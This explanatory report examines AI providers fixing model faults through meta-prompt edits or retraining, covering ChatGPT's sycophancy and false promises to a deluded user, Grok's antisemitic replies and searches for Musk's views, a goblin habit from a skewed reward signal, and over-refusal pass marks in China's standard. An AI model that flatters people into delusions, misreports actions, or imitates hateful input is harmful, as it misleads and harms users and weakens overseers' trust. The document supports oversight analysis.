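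The rollback didn't end ChatGPT's tendency to encourage people too much. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of chats from an episode in May 2025, the month after the rollback. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. One person's chats can't show how common such episodes were.

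### Grok's 16 hours

Users of the social network X can mention xAI's chatbot Grok in a post and get a public reply. To generate the reply, the software sends the model that post and others in the thread, some of which may be hateful.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around the model began adding outdated instructions to Grok's input. By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies that morning and switched Grok off on X in the afternoon, 16 hours after the update. Late that Friday, it published an apology and an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

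xAI's engineers removed instructions in a series of ablations and found three lines that they held responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in the reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. But in a thread full of abuse, the instruction to reflect a post's tone is in effect an instruction to be abusive. A test that used only ordinary posts, such as a thread about gardening, would probably have missed the problem because the instruction is harmless there. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" to be engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

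xAI deleted the added instructions, restructured the software and published the new meta prompt. It also simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the hateful replies, to confirm that Grok no longer responded to them in the same way. This is the right test for such a fix, but the company did not publish the results or say how much each of the three lines had contributed.

Outsiders had first suspected different lines from the ones xAI blamed. Over the holiday weekend before the incident, xAI had added lines to Grok's public meta prompt that told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as PBS reported. After the incident, people noticed that xAI had removed the second line. Willison had guessed that the added lines caused the problem, and later noted that the lines xAI blamed did not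 appear in any of the meta prompts it had published.

xAI had therefore undone two changes within days of each other, and nobody outside the company could tell which one mattered. There is one clue. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised meta prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, as long as empirical evidence supported them. xAI would hardly have kept that instruction if its ablations had pointed to it.

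Some people doubted that any meta prompt could explain what happened. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, published before xAI's explanation, he said that relying on one line of a meta prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the meta prompt can't push other companies' models into racism.

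Both objections are compatible with xAI's account. The same three lines might make one model cheeky and another vicious, depending on their weights. The old instructions could have triggered the behaviour even if Grok's training made it unusually easy to trigger. Anyone can test part of this by giving the three lines and a hateful thread to another company's model. If that model refuses or replies politely, Bicking is right that the weights matter, but xAI may still be right about what changed on 7 July.

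Deleting the lines may have been enough to end this particular problem for users of X. But it did not change Grok's weights, so the model was just as likely as before to imitate hateful posts if another instruction prompted it to.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and within a week it had to deal with two more faults. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, because it has none, and sometimes found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". The first incident had thus become source material for the next one. Asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said.

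The Decoder noted that Grok 4's meta prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views, so xAI had no faulty line to delete and added new instructions instead. Willison (2025) found that one was to base answers on Grok's own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another was not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to this second instruction, presumably because some users could still get Grok to search. According to The Decoder, xAI also said it intended to correct the searches for Musk's views in the model itself.

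### OpenAI's goblins

The best evidence about trained habits comes from OpenAI's models, which increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. The habit was harmless, and mentions of goblins are much easier to count than flattery. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) includes several counts.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI apparently took no action on either word at that stage.

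The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and this time analysts found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose between several personalities, each with its own meta prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its replies contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other replies.

The Nerdy meta prompt partly explained the goblin mentions. It instructed the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange, but did not mention goblins. Because mentions had increased from one model to the next, OpenAI also suspected its training. OpenAI used a reward signal to teach models the Nerdy style, and its researchers compared how that signal scored different replies to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it gave higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to replies without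 them. This was unintended, as the signal was supposed to favour playful language in general.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy meta prompt was present. To see whether the habit appeared only with that prompt, researchers tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without it during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the rate without the prompt started much lower. Reinforcement learning had changed weights that the model used for every reply.

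OpenAI believes that a second process spread the habit further. Developers often fine-tune a model on model-written replies. When some of these replies mentioned goblins, the model learned to mention them more often, so the next batch of replies contained more of them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

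OpenAI first tried a quick change, withdrawing the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. If all Nerdy users had switched to other personalities, the figures imply a fall of about two-thirds. The remaining third came from replies written without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 then launched without a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Withdrawing the meta prompt had removed its effect on replies but not the habit learned in training.

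GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex, the company's programming agent, noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's meta prompt. The line, which Willison quotes from the published instructions, bars the model from mentioning goblins, trolls, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly calls for one. The exception is needed because someone may use Codex to write a game with trolls in it.

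OpenAI did not publish how often Codex mentioned goblins with and without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. But the company clearly did not think the instruction had removed the model's underlying tendency, because it also explained how users who wanted the creatures back could run Codex without it.

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes address both causes it found. Its April 2026 account came too early to include results, so it is not evidence that they worked. A filter that matches words can also remove good examples, which is presumably why the researchers checked how the model was using the word "frog".

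### Telling a prompt fault from a trained habit

These cases suggest that deleting a line from the meta prompt can fix a fault the line caused, but adding a line can only suppress a habit the model learned in training. Anthropic fixed a fault of the first kind when it removed the length limit from Claude Code, and so did xAI when it deleted the old instructions, if its explanation is correct. The lines against flattery, goblins and searches for Musk's views were stopgaps that suppressed trained habits.

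A provider that has changed both its model and its meta prompt can find the cause of a new defect by testing all four combinations of the old and new models and prompts. Suppose the pharmacy does this after its chatbot starts to flatter customers. The table shows the defect rates it might find in three situations.

| Cause of the flattery | Old model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | New model, old prompt | New model, new prompt |
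|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new prompt | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| The new model | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| The combination | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% |

If the pharmacy tested only the first and last combinations, it would see a rise from 2% to 20% in every case and could not identify the cause. The other two tests would take perhaps an afternoon. A similar test could have settled the early dispute about ChatGPT's meta prompt, and OpenAI had everything it needed to run one.

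When a new model and a new prompt cause trouble only in combination, the pharmacy can fix it by restoring either the old model or the old prompt. Grok may have been such a case, in which a model unusually willing to imitate hateful posts was instructed to imitate posts. In that case, deleting the instructions fixes the product but leaves the model unchanged, so the fault may return when someone writes a similar line for another reason.

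A habit can also come from both the prompt and the training, as the goblins did. The Nerdy prompt made them far more common, but they also appeared without it. In such cases, the provider can remove the prompt and measure how much of the behaviour is left for retraining to fix.

Even when suppression works well, it protects only the products whose meta prompt contains the line. If another company built its own programming agent on GPT-5.5, its users could see mentions of goblins until someone at the company noticed and wrote a similar rule. Retraining changes the model for everyone who uses the new version.

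An instruction may also fail to change a model's strong tendencies very much. According to The Decoder, when xAI edited Grok's meta prompt to push its answers to the political right, they moved that way on more than half of the questions in a *New York Times* test but still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

### Whether stopgaps hide the cause

Critics of quick fixes object that they pile up while the underlying problem remains. Zvi Mowshowitz made a general version of this argument in his AI newsletter, thezvi, in July 2026. He wrote that fixing problems as they appear can work if developers use each one to find what is wrong underneath, but that those who "patch the marginal issue over and over" are sitting on a time bomb. He was discussing OpenAI's approach to models that circumvent their restrictions, not meta prompts in particular, but the argument fits Grok 4, where xAI had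 to extend one of the new lines in its meta prompt soon after adding it.

A stopgap can hide the cause of a problem. OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins because they were so concentrated in the replies of one personality. If it had banned the word in all of ChatGPT's meta prompts in November 2025, there would have been fewer mentions to count and perhaps no visible pattern. The reward signal would still have favoured them, and the company might have discovered this only when the habit appeared in a product without the ban.

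Complaints also become less useful once a stopgap has made a fault rare. The users who still encounter it may look like isolated cases, and their reports may not reach anyone. When Allan Brooks tried to report his experience, ChatGPT told him it would send the conversation to OpenAI for review, which Adler describes as one of several false promises. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages in these chats, so a provider that waits for complaints can miss evidence that its existing software could find.

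The usual argument for quick changes is that they protect users while the provider looks for the cause. This argument was strong in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Five days after the edit, OpenAI still described its explanation as an early assessment, so waiting for a full diagnosis would have exposed many of them to the flattering model for longer. The argument was also reasonable for Codex, since nobody would restart GPT-5.5's training over mentions of goblins. OpenAI later addressed both problems in the models themselves, by restoring an older version of GPT-4o and correcting the training of GPT-5.5's successors.

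The objection and the reply are both right, and a provider can satisfy both by continuing to measure the behaviour without the stopgap. Suppose the pharmacy adds a line against flattery to its prompt, and finds a defect rate on its measurement set of 12% without the line and 2% with it. Customers get the version with the line. When the developer releases a new model, the pharmacy tests both versions again. If the rates are now 11% and 2%, the model still flatters without the line, so the line has to stay. If both are 2%, the pharmacy can delete it. Without this test, the line would probably stay in the prompt for years, because nobody would know whether it was safe to remove.

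The test also gives the pharmacy specific evidence to report to the model's developer, the only party that can correct the weights. With a set of conversations in which the chatbot flatters customers 12% of the time, the developer can reproduce the problem and check whether further training has reduced it, whereas a general complaint about flattery is easy to dismiss.

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and turned the failures into evaluations. It found that progress on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Publishing the cause of a fault lets other companies that build on the model check whether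 their own meta prompts have been masking it. However, the procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to disclose.

How long a provider can rely on a stopgap depends on how much harm its failures cause. Suppose an instruction reduces a behaviour from 10% of relevant conversations to 0.5%. If a product has a million such conversations a week, the behaviour still occurs in 5,000 of them. The provider can wait for the next model if the behaviour is an unwanted mention of goblins, but if the model is encouraging people's delusions, the provider should restore an older model or switch the feature off until it has something better. xAI switched a feature off on the afternoon of 8 July, when it stopped Grok from replying on X.

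## Who can change these controls and who can inspect them

Because a meta prompt can be edited in minutes, an employee with access can break a chatbot as quickly as fix it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI edited the meta prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about unrelated topics, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

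xAI said the edit directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI restored the previous meta prompt but did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder noted that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee. If two people could make such edits within three months, the company's procedures were at least partly at fault.

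xAI also blamed the May edit for a reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis killed six million Jews, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. This is possible, but an instruction about South Africa doesn't obviously lead to Holocaust denial. Someone could check by asking the same question many times with and without the edit.

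xAI announced that employees could no longer change the meta prompt without a review, that a team would monitor Grok around the clock, and that the company would publish its meta prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could comment on them.

Requiring a second reviewer is a simple way to guard against a harmful change by a single employee, but it can delay an urgent repair. The pharmacy could require two people to approve new wording and still let one person restore an earlier prompt, since someone has already reviewed that text. Reviewers can also miss a bad edit. The outdated instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 arrived in a software update, less than two months after xAI announced the new rules.

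### What the companies publish

xAI put its prompts in a public repository called grok-prompts. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry written about a year later, the files are templates with the instructions for the main chat assistant, search summaries and a feature that explains posts.

The repository is only useful as a record if it matches what Grok receives. Willison noticed in July 2025 that xAI updated it by hand, and recommended that new prompts appear there automatically when xAI starts using them. With a manual process, the edits that most need scrutiny are the most likely to be missing, because an employee who makes an unauthorised change is unlikely to publish it.

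Anthropic's *System Prompts* is a dated list of the meta prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. In August 2026, it had 29 entries for 17 models, going back to July 2024. When a model has several entries, bold type marks what changed. The list leaves out Claude's developer interface, where other companies supply their own instructions. It also wouldn't have shown the length limit that damaged Claude Code, because that limit was in the prompt for a product the list doesn't cover.

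Older models on the list have up to four entries, but every model since the Claude 4.6 generation has only one. Anthropic explains that each of these newer models is a single fixed snapshot. This means the weights don't change, but a company can edit a meta prompt without changing the weights. Readers can't be sure whether Anthropic no longer edits the prompt after a model's release or lists only the first version.

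OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and the instructions for Codex, so outsiders could read the line about goblins. It has been less open about ChatGPT's meta prompt. In May 2025, The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that had made their prompts public. People who want to read ChatGPT's instructions can turn to unofficial collections of leaked prompts. *How to use*, the guide to one of these collections, lists current and older prompts for ChatGPT, its personalities and Google's Gemini.

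The public knows much less about block lists than about meta prompts. Anthropic's list and xAI's repository contain only meta prompts. Users discovered the names that stopped ChatGPT when those names came up in their conversations, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt had to guess the hashed words in GitHub's list one at a time. A person whose name is on such a list may never find out or get a chance to object.

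### Replaying Grok's old prompts

Access to old prompts lets outsiders test how each one changes a model's answers to the same questions, which would otherwise require the company's help. *The New York Times* did this for its article *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, which examined thousands of answers, according to the public radio station WUSF (2025).

The reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used its developer interface and included the meta prompts xAI had used at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains.

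One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, after Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of repeating the established media. By 6 July, the meta prompt included an instruction to give politically incorrect answers. With that prompt, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents in the replay.

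By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI could evidently change Grok's politics quickly, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

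The totals are weaker evidence of a general shift to the right than they first appear. Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left. The calculation for the pharmacy's 42 changed conversations also works here:

(21 − 14)² / (21 + 14) = 1.4

This is far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so another set of 41 questions might well have shown no overall shift. The difference between economic and social questions is more informative, as is the comparison with "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Unprompted Grok's answers to the same questions were much more neutral and were similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If both versions used the same weights, the slant came from the meta prompt.

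The replay also can't fully reproduce what people saw on X. Grok's replies there depend on the surrounding thread as well as the meta prompt, and the model behind the developer interface might have changed since May. Wang and colleagues found that adding a chat product's circulated meta prompt to developer requests hardly narrowed the gap between the chat product and the developer interface. A replay of the published prompts would also have missed the unpublished lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.

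### China's keyword library and pass marks

In China, a national standard covers both block lists and tests of behaviour. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), whose number is GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these figures:

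| Requirement | Minimum size and update interval | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None | Reference appendix |
| Questions that test for unsafe output | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90% of outputs acceptable | Pass mark in the main text, size in the appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
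| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | At most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

An output is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Some, such as obscenity, discrimination and invasion of privacy, would be familiar to any provider. Others are political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The keyword library must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks in the political and public-order group and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 entries, so a provider has considerable freedom in choosing the other 7,500.

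A minimum size is an odd way to regulate a block list, since extra entries can also cause wrong blocks, and the standard doesn't limit how many acceptable messages the library may stop. The standard also requires providers to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited text, and to announce this rule in advance. Innocent users could lose access because of wrong matches, as with Copilot Designer's similar penalty.

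The standard's limits on over-refusal are better designed. A provider can't pass by training the model to avoid politics, because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups. The main text also requires the model to answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to get prohibited content.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so an output filter can't help a provider pass, but a meta prompt can because it takes effect before the model writes anything. The test questions are chosen to provoke unacceptable outputs, so the rate of such outputs in ordinary use should be much lower than 10%.

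For the refusal tests, assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set. A model that would refuse only 93% of all such questions still has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% on 300 of them. A provider that was allowed to repeat the test with new samples could easily get such a model to pass. Monthly updates to the question banks make it harder to train a model on the exact questions.

These numbers may not be binding. The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. The 90% figure is in the main text, which sets out what providers "shall" do, but the library's size and the two refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for Reference". However, according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services, so a provider that ignores it may have difficulty getting approval. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that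 the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models.

The standard doesn't give the public access to these controls. Providers must tell users about the service's limitations and give summary information about its models and algorithms, but the transparency clause doesn't mention the meta prompt or the keyword library.

### American procurement rules

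The US government has used its purchases to influence how companies configure their models. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first requires truthful answers to factual questions. The second requires ideological neutrality and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

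The order (Federal Register, 2025) instructs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt (the meta prompt), specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A vendor could therefore disclose its evaluations instead of the meta prompt. The exception for judgements that users can readily see also suggests that a slanted instruction might be acceptable if the vendor disclosed it.

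The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December. It divides the information that agencies request into two levels. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or system, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The meta prompt and the types of output that a vendor's filters restrict are only on the second, "enhanced" level, for agencies that decide they need more. Naming the types reveals much less than handing over a block list, since an agency could learn that a filter covers hate speech without finding out that it also stops the word "Israel".

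Under the guidance, an agency can also ask companies that resell another developer's model which classifiers, meta prompts and filters they have added. But the guidance doesn't require the agency or the company to publish this information.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. She pointed out that an earlier procurement memo required independent evaluation of AI systems, while the guidance did not mention it. Agencies also only had to change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for stricter procurement rules and had joined others in objecting to the government's use of Grok. Her criticism of self-evaluation is still sound, because vendors choose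 which tests to run and have an interest in passing them.

A newer contract clause gives the government more power to test models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued it in autumn 2026, effective 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the text. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, and can suspend the model at any time.

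Contractors must also report certain changes within seven calendar days, including those that materially increase bias or weaken safety guardrails. An edit to a meta prompt or block list could fall under this rule. But such an edit takes only minutes, and Grok's July incident lasted 16 hours, so a similar incident in a government product could be over days before the notice was due. The contractor also has to measure bias to know that an edit increased it.

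The clause applies only when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI, and it does not give members of the public a right to see the prompt of a commercial chatbot they use. The agency still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking.

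### Reading the prompt or testing the product

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), researchers at the universities of Cambridge and Duisburg-Essen, object to treating a meta prompt as proof that a model is safe. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, they argue that a prompt shows what the developer wants the model to do, whereas a regulator needs to know what the model does. A regulator that approves a product because its prompt includes "be truthful" is certifying only the developer's intention.

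They also point out that people and models may interpret the same words differently. A regulator who reads "ideologically neutral" has to decide whether the model should present disputed evidence, refuse a false premise or avoid certain terms, because the instruction doesn't specify. Discussing Grok in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" because they are still predicting the next word.

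If a regulator only read prompts, a provider could deceive it by writing an exemplary meta prompt and fine-tuning the model to behave differently, or by hiding code in the prompt that a human reader would overlook. Neumann and colleagues therefore want regulators to examine how the deployed product behaves. They recommend adversarial tests, tests in several languages, and checks for both needless refusals and unsafe replies, all repeated after each update to the prompt.

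The flattering career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied supports this view, because an inspector who read only its meta prompt would have approved it.

A test result applies only to the version tested. If a regulator had tested Grok on 13 May 2025 and found nothing wrong, the result would have been out of date by the next morning. Tests also miss situations that nobody thought to include. A careful reader of Grok's instruction to reflect a post's tone might have thought to test it on an abusive thread. Neumann and colleagues accept that prompts are useful in this way, and they want providers to document each version, the reason for each change and who approved it, so that others can connect a change in behaviour with its cause.

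Providers have some good reasons for keeping their controls secret. A person who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for a request that it doesn't cover, and a published block list shows which spellings to avoid. A competitor can copy a meta prompt that took months to test. Publishing a list of people's names could itself cause harm by drawing attention to those who had asked for privacy. Vought's guidance tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data, though its only example is model weights.

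The security argument for keeping meta prompts secret is fairly weak. Users have repeatedly extracted them, so secrecy hides the text from ordinary customers but not from the determined people it is supposed to stop. Willison reported that xAI doesn't protect Grok's prompts because, according to the company, users should be able to see what it is asking Grok to do. This argument is strong when an instruction affects political answers or medical advice, because users can't easily recognise the company's choice in them. A pharmacy also loses little by publishing its prompt's rule about doses, since a parent who reads it learns mainly that a pharmacist will answer the question.

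The argument for secrecy is stronger for block lists, but a provider can disclose a good deal without revealing the entries. It can publish the categories, the number of entries and the share of blocks that were wrong. It can tell users when a list has stopped a reply, and let people ask whether their name is on it. An independent auditor could read the full list in confidence.

A provider can also prove when it changed a meta prompt without revealing the text. Its software could publish a hash of the prompt, the kind of code GitHub used to conceal its list, whenever a new version goes live. A prompt of several hundred words is practically impossible to guess from its hash, unlike a single word. An auditor who later receives the text can compute its hash and check that it matches the one published on that date. If xAI's software had done this automatically in May 2025, anyone watching could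 have seen at 3:15 in the morning that Grok's instructions had changed, but could not have read the new ones.
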